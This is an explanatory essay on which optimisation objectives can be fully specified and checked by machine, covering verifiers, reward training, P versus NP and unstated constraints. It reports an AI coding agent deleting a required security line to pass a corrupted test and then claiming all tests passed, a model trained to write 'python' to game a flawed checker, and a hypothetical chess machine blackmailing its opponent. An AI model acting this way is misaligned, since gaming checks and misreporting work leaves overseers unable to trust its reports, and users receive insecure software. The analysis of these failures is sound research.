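# Which objectives can be fully specified and verified for machine optimisation, and which need human judgement

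## What it means to specify and to verify an objective

Machine optimisation uses computers to find solutions that score well on a stated objective. The optimiser may be a program that searches through candidate answers, or a training procedure that adjusts an AI model until its answers score higher. In both cases a person has to state the objective, and someone or something has to judge the results. The objective is what the person tells the optimiser to maximise or satisfy, which can differ from what the person wants.

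The objective of a Sudoku can be fully specified and verified. Every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once, and the printed digits must stay where they are. Any grid that meets those rules is a solution, and a short program can check whether a grid meets them in a fraction of a second.

A repair to a web application is harder to specify and verify. When a user reports a fault, the programmer who fixes it can run the team's tests, small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do, so a computer can check a proposed repair in minutes. But the user also wants the repair to leave other features working and open no security hole, and the next programmer to read it should be able to follow it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a case in which a corrupted test contradicted the written task. An AI coding agent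 made the test pass by deleting a line that resets a visitor's session identifier, a security defence that the task explicitly required it to preserve, and then reported that all tests passed. Tests and descriptions also come into conflict without tampering, and Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 such cases from recent public code repositories.

In a city that wants a better housing policy, tenants, homeowners, builders and people who have not yet moved there want different things, and more data would not settle which of them should give way. Even if the council chose a measure, such as the number of homes completed within ten years, it would have to wait ten years for the result, and nobody could rerun the decade under a different policy to find out what the chosen one contributed.

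### Completeness and the cost of checking

These tasks differ in whether anyone can write the goal down completely and in how much effort it takes to check a result against what they wrote. These two differences are easy to confuse.

A specification is the written or coded statement of an objective. It is complete if whatever satisfies it also satisfies the intended goal. A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed solution without human judgement at the time of checking. The Sudoku program and the set of software tests are both verifiers.

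An objective can be completely specified and still take too much computation to check. The rules of chess define the best move in any position exactly, but the economist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon pointed out in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that a program has to replace "best move" with an approximate measure of how good a position looks. Searching every path through the game would involve about 10^120 move choices. Minsky (1961) remarked in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that even a computer built from all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to do this. Chess programs now beat every human player, but in most positions they cannot prove that their move is the best one.

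| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | A Sudoku: the rules are the whole goal, and a program applies them at once | The best move in chess: the rules define it, but proving it can take an impossible search |
| Incomplete specification | A software fix judged by its tests: the tests run in minutes but omit part of what the user wants | A city's housing policy: people disagree on the goal, and results take years |

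A task's place in the grid depends on what its owner wants. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark that measures whether AI systems can improve on known solutions, makes a similar point about its own categories, using the example of a software fix. Usually any patch that passes the tests is acceptable, but the same bug can become a different kind of problem if the objective is to make the fewest possible edits or to be robust across a larger set of tests. Likewise in the grid, the tests are a complete specification for a programmer who wants nothing except to pass them, and are incomplete only relative to a larger goal.

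An unstated constraint is a requirement of the intended goal that is absent from the specification. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) defines a basic problem by its starting state, the goal states to reach and the failure states to avoid. In these terms, an unstated constraint is often a failure state that the specification omits. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the intended goal, such as the number of tests passed instead of a sound repair, or the number of homes completed instead of good housing.

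### The two experts

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a working test for whether a specification is complete, which can be used before an optimiser finds a gap. The test comes from designing tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. Two experts receive the same task description, and each independently writes a verifier. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one verifier should pass the other.

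Two programmers would write Sudoku checkers that agree on every grid. For the web application, one expert might check the security defence while the other checked only the reported fault, so the repair that deleted the defence would fail the first verifier and pass the second. For the housing policy, the experts would probably never write a verifier, because they would not agree on what to count.

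Bercovich calls this a rough, intuitive guide, and it depends on what competent readers take for granted. In one case he describes, an AI model reviewing a task flagged the instructions as insufficient because a test assumed that a person was shorter than three metres, which no expert would need to be told. A specification is therefore complete only for a reader with certain background knowledge. An optimiser that lacks this knowledge, or is not rewarded for using it, may find loopholes that experts would ignore. Agreement between experts is also limited evidence, because they may share a blind spot or faithfully implement a requirement that was itself a mistake. Bercovich notes that long, AI-generated instructions that nobody has audited can be well specified and still wrong.

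*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with AI models in place of the experts. It gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked them to write a verifier for each task. It then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate cheats. The verifiers from the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of the valid ones. Every model's verifiers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones.

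Those figures do not measure how vague the instructions were. On a credit-card task, one GPT-6 Astra verifier failed all nine valid solutions because they included a harmless look-up. The task permitted the look-up, but the model had mistakenly left it off its list of allowed operations. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution, right or wrong. The experiment shows that writing a good verifier is harder than solving the task once, because a verifier has to recognise every valid answer, while a solver needs to find only one.

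An incomplete specification might be incomplete because nobody bothered to finish it, or because nobody could. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, builds a taxonomy on this difference. In a fully verifiable task, such as arithmetic or a formal proof, the request settles what counts as a correct answer. In an ideally verifiable task the missing information exists but is not in the request, as when a programmer could resolve an ambiguous instruction by asking the client. In an unverifiable task, such as creative writing, correctness depends on tastes or values that have no fixed answer. Majumdar expresses the idea as a ceiling on reliability,

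R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the request X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty which the request removes. The shortfall, 1 − R*, is the sum of a part that more information could close and a part that no information could.

This refines the bottom row of the grid. Somebody could supply most of the information missing from the software tests, but at least some of what is missing from the housing policy cannot be supplied. The taxonomy leaves out the resources that checking requires, and the formula does not identify which tasks have a gap that nothing can close. Majumdar sorts tasks by example and supports the sorting by observing that top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that levelled off did so near a perfect score. Inconsistent graders could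 produce the same pattern in writing. How much of human judgement falls into the permanent gap remains in dispute.

### When the verifier is wrong

Even when a specification is complete, the program that applies it, called a verifier, can err. It can pass a bad solution (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject). Both errors are common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the verifiers that AI developers use in training. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Some AI models acting as judges have made the opposite error, approving a response that consisted of a single colon.

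When good solutions are scarce, most of the candidates a verifier accepts can be wrong, even if its false-accept rate is low. Suppose an optimiser produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are right. The verifier accepts all 10 and wrongly accepts 2% of the other 990, which is about 20. About two-thirds of the candidates it accepts are therefore wrong.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, give the general formula. Let M be the share of candidates that are right and not already known, U the share that are wrong, r the fraction of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and δ the fraction of wrong ones that it accepts. The wrong share of newly accepted solutions is then approximately

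δU / (rM + δU).

In the example this gives 0.0198 / 0.0298, or 66%. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates were right, only 15% of those the same verifier accepted would be wrong. If one were right, the figure would be 95%. False rejects raise the proportion of wrong answers further by removing good solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite one mathematics verifier that wrongly accepted 2.0% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 39.2% of good ones. At those rates, about three-quarters of the accepted candidates in the example would be wrong.

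The formula also gives the accuracy a verifier needs. If 10 candidates in 1,000 are right, keeping wrong candidates to 10% of those accepted means passing only about one bad candidate in 900. If one in 1,000 is right, the verifier may pass only about one in 9,000. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap, because a successful search uses up the easy discoveries and so makes the remaining ones rarer. The verifier therefore has to become more accurate as the search reaches the problems that people most want solved.

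The calculation assumes that errors occur at a steady rate whatever the optimiser does, which is often too optimistic. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which mostly slow training down, from systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer that a model can learn to produce. In one experiment in their survey, researchers built a checker for arithmetic problems that also rewarded wrong answers if they contained the word "python". A model got 85.6% of problems right on the first attempt when trained with a clean checker, but only 0.6% when trained with the flawed one. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified objective in a way that defeats the intended goal. It is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

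### Well-defined, ill-structured and wicked problems

The idea that a problem consists of a test for its solutions is about as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote a paper in 1952 that he recalled, in a 1982 commentary, as an attempt to clarify what "problem" meant. In the published version, *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, McCarthy (1956) called a problem well-defined if it comes with a test for proposed answers. The test must confirm a correct answer in a finite number of steps, but it may run for ever on a wrong one. Given such a test, a machine can find a solution, if one exists, by trying every possibility. McCarthy compared this to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in order. He conceded at the end of the paper that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined, in particular those with more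 or less satisfactory answers and no way to decide in reasonable time whether an answer could be better.

Minsky adopted the same definition and also concluded that well-defined problems are "in one sense" trivial, because blind search will eventually solve them, and that the difficulty lies in making the search practical. He also considered a weaker check, in which a device can only pick the better of two attempts. He argued that such a comparator does not define a goal, but that it does define progress if its preferences are consistent, so a machine can use it to do its best within a time limit. Many later attempts to optimise for human preferences start from comparisons of this kind. Mathematicians have since made precise the question of how far an efficient check guarantees an efficient search. It is now known as P versus NP, and *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) calls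 it the most fundamental open question in theoretical computer science.

Simon was less willing to assume that a test exists. His list of six features of a well-structured problem covers both dimensions of the grid. It begins with a definite criterion for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it, and ends with the requirement that all of this take a practicable amount of computation. An architect designing an original house has neither the criterion nor the mechanical process. The client mentions a budget and a number of rooms, and the remaining requirements emerge during the work. Choosing a heating system, for example, means considering the coldest night, which in turn means considering the walls. Each small step may be well structured even though the whole problem is not. Simon concluded that people encounter ill-structured problems, which become well structured only as someone prepares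 them for a solver. He saw no reason why machines could not help with that preparation by retrieving new requirements as they became relevant.

In the same year, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber were more pessimistic about public policy problems, which they called "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because each way of stating it already favours some kind of solution. The planner has no criterion for deciding when the work is finished. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, interested parties judge them differently, and every serious attempt changes the city for the next one. Simon's architect can discover the missing requirements by working on the house, but Rittel and Webber's planner may find that the requirements conflict and that choosing among them is a political act.

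Researchers disagree about which objectives can be fully specified and verified, and whether that set can be expanded. Some think machines can master any task whose results a program can check, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it (the generator–verifier gap). Others argue that real goals include unstated constraints, so a strong optimiser can satisfy the specification without achieving what was intended. A more hopeful view is that people can turn judgement itself into a score, and so extend optimisation from crisp tasks, which have clear criteria that experts agree on, to fuzzy ones, which do not. The most sceptical view is that even people cannot judge some tasks reliably, which would leave no reliable judgement to turn into a score.

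## The view that whatever can be checked can be mastered by machines

For most of the history of computing, a machine could do a job only if a programmer could write out the steps. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that someone predicting which jobs computers will take over should now ask whether a machine can verify the result. In the 1980s, he argues, a forecaster should have looked for work that follows a fixed procedure, such as typing or bookkeeping. Developers of neural networks do not have to write out the procedure. They supply an objective, and training searches for a program that scores well on it.

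Karpathy uses "specify" to mean writing out the method. To build a verifier, someone still has to state the goal precisely enough for a program to check whether it has been met, but nobody has to know how to reach it.

The AI researcher Jason Wei states the view more boldly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. His main evidence is that most of the benchmarks AI researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and AI has gone on to solve them.

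Supporters also expect machines to overtake people on such tasks, because a system that learns from verified success can keep any improvement it finds instead of only copying human performance. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, using strategies that human players had not thought of.

Models' success on benchmarks is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. As Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that is slow or ambiguous to grade would struggle to become popular, so researchers have concentrated on checkable tasks. Models could have succeeded at these tasks because the results can be checked or because researchers put more effort into them. In a 2026 talk, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy treats effort as a separate factor, explaining the uneven abilities of AI models by a combination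 of "verifiable" and "labs care". He attributes a jump in chess ability between two generations of OpenAI's models to a decision to add a large amount of chess data.

Mathematics is a better test, because mathematicians posed its open problems long before anyone wanted to train AI on them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes this as more progress in theoretical computer science in a day than in the previous three decades. It also notes that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. Proofs of the others could have been checked just as well, so checkability was not enough to get most of the problems solved.

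### Three lists of conditions

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set out three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI. The problem should have a massive space of possible answers, a clear objective to optimise, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He explained how these conditions fit together in a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026). Go has about 10^170 possible positions, far too many to examine, so a model learns from the data or the simulator which parts of the space are plausible, and the objective guides a search through those parts.

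Karpathy requires an environment in which an AI system can practise. The environment must be resettable, so that the system can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt.

Wei lists five properties, which two of his examples illustrate. One is the packing puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Wei judges that it has all five properties. The other is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. The remaining entries in the diet's column follow from how dietary trials work.

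| Property | Packing 11 hexagons | Judging a new diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes: a smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly: people weigh long life, body weight and enjoyment differently |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Yes: a program looks for overlaps and measures the side | No: many effects on health take years to appear |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Yes: computers can check thousands of packings in parallel | Barely: each diet needs its own group of volunteers |
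| Low noise: the score tracks the quality of the solution | Yes: the side length is the goal itself | No: volunteers stray from the diet and fall ill for unrelated reasons |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Yes: of two valid packings, the smaller wins | Yes: a trial can report degrees of benefit |

Even for the puzzle, the check confirms only that a packing is valid and how large it is, not that no smaller one exists. A machine can therefore beat the record, as Google's AlphaEvolve does on problems of this kind, without anyone knowing whether its packing is the smallest possible. Chess programs likewise choose moves without proof that they are the best.

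Improving one of the properties can worsen another. In the diet example, a researcher could measure the volunteers' cholesterol after a month instead of following them for ten years. The check would be much faster but also noisier, because cholesterol is only a proxy for health.

The three lists overlap on the need for a clear measure of success and many attempts that each use few resources, but each leaves out something that another includes. Only Hassabis asks what the system will learn from before it starts searching. He does not ask whether people agree on the objective or how reliably anyone can measure it. Only Karpathy requires that the system can start the task again from the same point, which rules out tasks such as setting a city's housing policy. He requires the reward to be automatic but not that it be correct. Wei covers that by requiring low noise, but he treats a solution as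 a finished object to inspect, which suits a packing problem better than a negotiation in which each move changes what the other side does next.

None of the lists requires a complete specification. The low-noise condition comes closest, but a score can track quality well across ordinary solutions and still fail on the unusual ones that a strong optimiser finds. The lists also assume that someone has already chosen the problem, though Hassabis himself calls asking the right question the hardest part of science.

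### How a model learns from a verifier

Much of the optimism rests on a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from its own attempts. The developer collects problems that each come with a verifier. The model attempts each problem several times, and its attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common version, the training program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. It then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, and repeats the process on other problems.

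Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 of them pass. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Rarer successes count for more. If only one attempt passes, it gets +0.875 and the failures get −0.125 each. If none or all of the attempts pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before a verifier can help it succeed more often. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 8 attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a pass, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted. At one success in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 would contain a pass. This is one reason a perfectly checkable problem can stay unsolved.

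Graded scores reduce the difficulty. Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and each of 8 attempts fails at least one. A pass-or-fail verifier gives all 8 the same score. If the verifier instead reports the share of tests passed, an attempt that passes six scores higher than one that passes two, and training can favour it. Wei's fifth property requires this kind of score. He adds that developers can turn a pass-or-fail check into a continuous reward by averaging it over many examples. Such an average can rank two versions of a model, but it cannot rank 8 failed attempts at one problem. Partial credit can also steer training towards a program that passes six easy tests but can't be developed into one that passes the other four.

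Training also reinforces the verifier's mistakes. The model in the earlier example learned to write "python" in its answers because it was trained this way with a flawed verifier. For tasks that have no verifier, Karpathy expects developers to rely on imitation, or to hope that skills carry over from tasks that have one.

### Preparing a task for checking

Wei argues that people can make more tasks checkable by preparing in advance. Judging an answer to a competition mathematics problem takes skill, but anyone with the answer key can do it at once. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a thorough set of tests checks any submission quickly, and the programming practice site LeetCode relies on such tests. Sometimes preparation helps only in part. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones is enough to check many answers, but someone still has to look up any player who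 is not on it.

A developer does the work of preparing a check once, at the start, however many attempts the model then makes. This suits training, which may involve millions of attempts. But an answer key exists only for a problem that somebody has already solved. A verifier for an open problem has to check solutions against rules instead of a known answer, as the packing program does.

For software, the argument depends on Wei's condition that the tests have "ample coverage". Such tests are hard to write. In the VerifierBench experiment, the best model's verifiers rejected about a third of the valid solutions. Wei may also underestimate how much a check has to cover. He says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, even though it takes engineers years to build. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

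Some facts are definite, but a verifier has no access to them. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes how the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found many subtle errors that nobody else would have detected. To catch them, a verification system might have to contact him before approving the text. O'Reilly welcomes Karpathy's emphasis on verification but warns that verification could be harder than training the models.

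Karpathy is more hopeful, and says in the 2026 talk that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he suggests a panel of AI models as judges. This is a very loose sense of "verifiable". A panel's opinion may be useful, but it does not have the objective truth or low noise that Wei requires, so success on packing puzzles is little reason to expect the same success on essays.

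### Grading occupations

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, apply this way of thinking to the whole US economy. They took 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations from O*NET, a US database that describes what workers do. For each task they asked an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, how feasible it would be to build an environment in which AI could learn it. Tasks that need a physical body scored zero, which covered 43.9% of the tasks scored. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

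- whether a program can check the result, or experts would dispute it
- how faithfully and cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from one instance to the next
- how few decisions it requires in sequence
- how often feedback arrives, and how specific it is
- whether an AI system can do the work through code, without clicking through screens designed for people
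- whether the work leaves a product that someone can grade on its own

If S is a task's average rating, its score on the index is

100 × (S − 1) / 9,

which runs from 0 to 100. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders at 75.5 and payroll clerks at 75.2. Forty-seven occupations scored zero, including dishwashers and stonemasons. The ranking differs from an older index based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Chief executives and musicians rank high on the older index but low on this one, because their work is hard to simulate and has subjective criteria for success. Power plant operators and railroad conductors rank higher on this index than on the older one, because instruments show the results of their actions immediately. Among tasks that did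 not need a body, the lowest average ratings were for variability (4.4) and checking (5.2), so weak verification appears to be a common obstacle in office work.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tested the index by repeating the scoring with two other AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The new occupation scores had correlations of 0.971 and 0.965 respectively with the originals. The rubric therefore gives stable results, but all three models could share the same errors. The correlation with the older index was 0.912 across all tasks, but much of that came from both indices giving low scores to physical work. It fell to 0.379 once they left those tasks out, and to slightly below zero against a version of the older index that people had scored. A low correlation need not be a fault, since the two indices measure different things, but it leaves the new index without outside support. Moreira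 Tomei and Klein Teeselink list a comparison with observed automation as a next step.

Weighting all eight dimensions equally also fits poorly with the view behind the index. A task rated 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on checking would score 87.5, higher than any occupation in the study. If verification is essential to training, that task should score close to zero. Such lopsided ratings are probably rare, because the ratings mostly rise and fall together. But mental health counsellors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, although the rubric uses psychotherapy outcomes as its example of contested judgement. The scoring prompt also stated that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes. The index therefore shows where the view would predict automation, but it is not evidence that the view is right.

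### Whether checking is easier than finding

Much of the view's appeal comes from the idea that checking an answer takes less effort than finding one. Wei accepts that this has exceptions. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Computer scientists study this gap by comparing two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time.

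3-SAT is a problem in NP. Its input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition specifies values for three of the variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. A program can check an assignment by reading through the list, but finding one by trial and error may mean trying all 2^n assignments, about a million for 20 variables and 10^30 for 100.

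Most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for the belief. Many people have tried and failed to find a polynomial-time algorithm for problems like 3-SAT, and such an algorithm would also make every other problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. The author finds the second reason more compelling but accepts that neither is a proof.

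This belief supports the view's premise but undermines its conclusion. If P and NP differ, checking is easier than finding for some problems, but no algorithm can solve those problems in polynomial time in every case, so machines could not efficiently master every checkable task. Wei's law allows for this by covering only tasks that are "possible to solve", but that qualification also protects it from refutation, since its defenders can always say that a checkable task that stays unsolved was not possible to solve.

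Hassabis suspects that P and NP differ, but he thinks that a model trained in advance with an enormous amount of computation can then find approximately optimal answers quickly. He thinks this works for many natural systems because they have patterns that a model can learn. Whether P equals NP is a question about the worst case, while a biologist needs good answers about the proteins that exist.

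Critics of the premise add that NP is a biased sample. It contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show how common such problems are. They offer a counterexample in which producing a solution is easy but a general check is impossible. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, since a single instruction to print "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

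Defenders of the premise reply that the counterexample compares two different tasks. Writing a program that stops is easier than deciding whether somebody else's program stops. If the solver and the checker face the same question about the same program, anyone who can find the answer can also check it by working it out again and comparing. On that reading, checking never has to be much harder than solving.

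They also point out that a person who delegates work does not need to judge every possible result. The person can send back a program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one, or ask for evidence along with the result. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but someone who sees only the product may need a very long search to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is quick if whoever multiplied the primes also supplies them.

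These replies are weaker when a result has to be free of every fault. A reviewer can confirm a security hole once somebody points it out, often by attacking the program, but confirming that there are no holes requires ruling out every attack. Defenders suggest having a second AI system look for holes, so that people need to check only those it reports. That would catch many faults, but failing to find a hole does not prove that there are none. The problem is worse if the producer is trying to deceive the reviewer. RLVR can have a similar effect without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces whatever gets past the verifier.

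### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even where checking is easier than finding, the size of the gap is often a conjecture, and one of the best-known conjectures about it proved false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It states that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that this is false, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

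2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O hides a constant multiplier. The exponent still grows as n grows, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

The improvement grows very slowly with the number of variables. If the logarithms are natural and the hidden constant is 1, the exponent is about 0.71n for a million variables and still 0.36n for 10^100 variables. The result therefore matters much more for theory than for any immediate saving in computing time.

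Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. This success, on a question about the limits of search, is the kind that Wei's law predicts.

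Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue for many other results, such as that no algorithm can quickly find large groups of mutually connected points in a network, and those arguments no longer hold. But P versus NP remains open. As Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, refuting the hypothesis does not prove that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial, and by every known method, solving 3-SAT is still much harder than checking a solution.

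The result weakens one of the two reasons for believing that P and NP differ, namely the decades of failed attempts to find a faster algorithm. Those failures had also counted in favour of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, until two AI systems found such an algorithm in the same month. The other reason, that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, is as strong as before.

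## The view that real goals carry unstated constraints

Optimism about checkable tasks takes the verifier as given, but other researchers worry about what its writer left out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers a system that can affect n variables but whose objective depends on only k of them. He argues that the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Russell compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then touched his food.

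The word "often" is needed because an optimiser has no reason to change a variable that does not affect its score. The variables most at risk are those that trade off against the stated objective. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. The colour of the dashboard lights does not affect the journey time, so the car can leave it alone. But the car arrives sooner if it drives as fast as it can, brakes as late as possible and ignores red lights.

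Russell and Norvig (2020), in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, contrast driving with chess, where the rules define the objective. The driving goal "reach the destination safely" leaves out how much risk is acceptable. Every journey carries some risk, and a car that put safety above everything else would stay in the garage. The designer has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how hard it may brake with a passenger inside, and these questions are difficult to answer in advance.

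Even in chess, the objective is complete only if the machine can do nothing except move pieces. Russell and Norvig point out that a machine able to act beyond the board, with winning as its sole objective, might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking. Whether an objective is complete therefore depends on what the optimiser can do as well as on what the specification contains. A Sudoku program can only fill in digits, so whoever writes its objective needs to consider little beyond how the grid is filled.

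### What happens to the goods that the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned Russell's argument into a mathematical model. Its example is a website's content recommendation system, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

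Suppose the system divides 100 units of resources among the four goods, and each good is worth the square root of the units it receives, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. An even split gives each good 25 units and a value of 5, for a total of 20, the most that 100 units can produce. The system then starts moving units from the two omitted goods to the two measured ones.

| Units in each measured good | Units in each omitted good | Score on the two measured goods | True value of all four |
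|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 34 | 16 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 41 | 9 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 49 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises and the true value falls at every step, with most of the fall coming near the end. Taking the first nine units from each omitted good lowers the true value by 0.3 in total, but taking the last unit from each lowers it by 1.9 and raises the score by only 0.1.

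The general model makes five assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- The objective mentions only some of the attributes, and its score rises with each one it mentions.
- The optimiser continues until the score is as high as it can go, or keeps rising without limit.
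- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the objective. This would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

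That result alone does not mean disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which optimisation will eventually bring true value down to any given level, however low, or below it. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, the result holds regardless of which attributes the designer omits and which method the optimiser uses.

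The budget example shows why the floor matters. With square roots, losing a good entirely removes only what that good contributed, so the total cannot end below 14.1. Suppose instead that each good is worth the natural logarithm of its units, which falls without limit as the good runs out. The even split is then worth 12.9. The total ends at 7.8 if the system must leave one unit in each omitted good, at −1.4 if it must leave only a hundredth of a unit, and at −19.8 if it must leave only a millionth. The most dangerous omissions are therefore things people cannot do without, such as the passenger's survival on the way to the airport.

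### Tasks that fit no simple reward

Some goals are hard to give to a machine even when they are stated in full. In reinforcement learning, developers usually express a goal as a reward for each action in each state, and the machine maximises the total over time. Researchers call this a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed in this form.

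Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. For example, a machine moves back and forth between a left room and a right room, each with buttons 1 and 2. Its task is to press different buttons in the two rooms, so the two acceptable policies are 1 on the left and 2 on the right, or the reverse.

Let V(a, b) be the total reward for always pressing a on the left and b on the right. Since each room contributes its own part of the total,

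V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2).

Both sides of the equation add up the same four contributions: button 1 on the left, button 2 on the left, button 1 on the right and button 2 on the right. If both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, V*, the left side is 2V*. Neither forbidden policy can earn more than V*, so both must earn exactly V*, and maximising the total does not exclude them. The equation also rules out the weaker aim of making both acceptable policies score higher than both forbidden ones, even if the acceptable policies' scores differ.

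The first conclusion still holds if the buttons affect where the machine goes next, as long as it visits both rooms. A policy is optimal only if it takes a best action in every state it visits. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both buttons must be best actions in both rooms, so any combination of buttons is optimal too.

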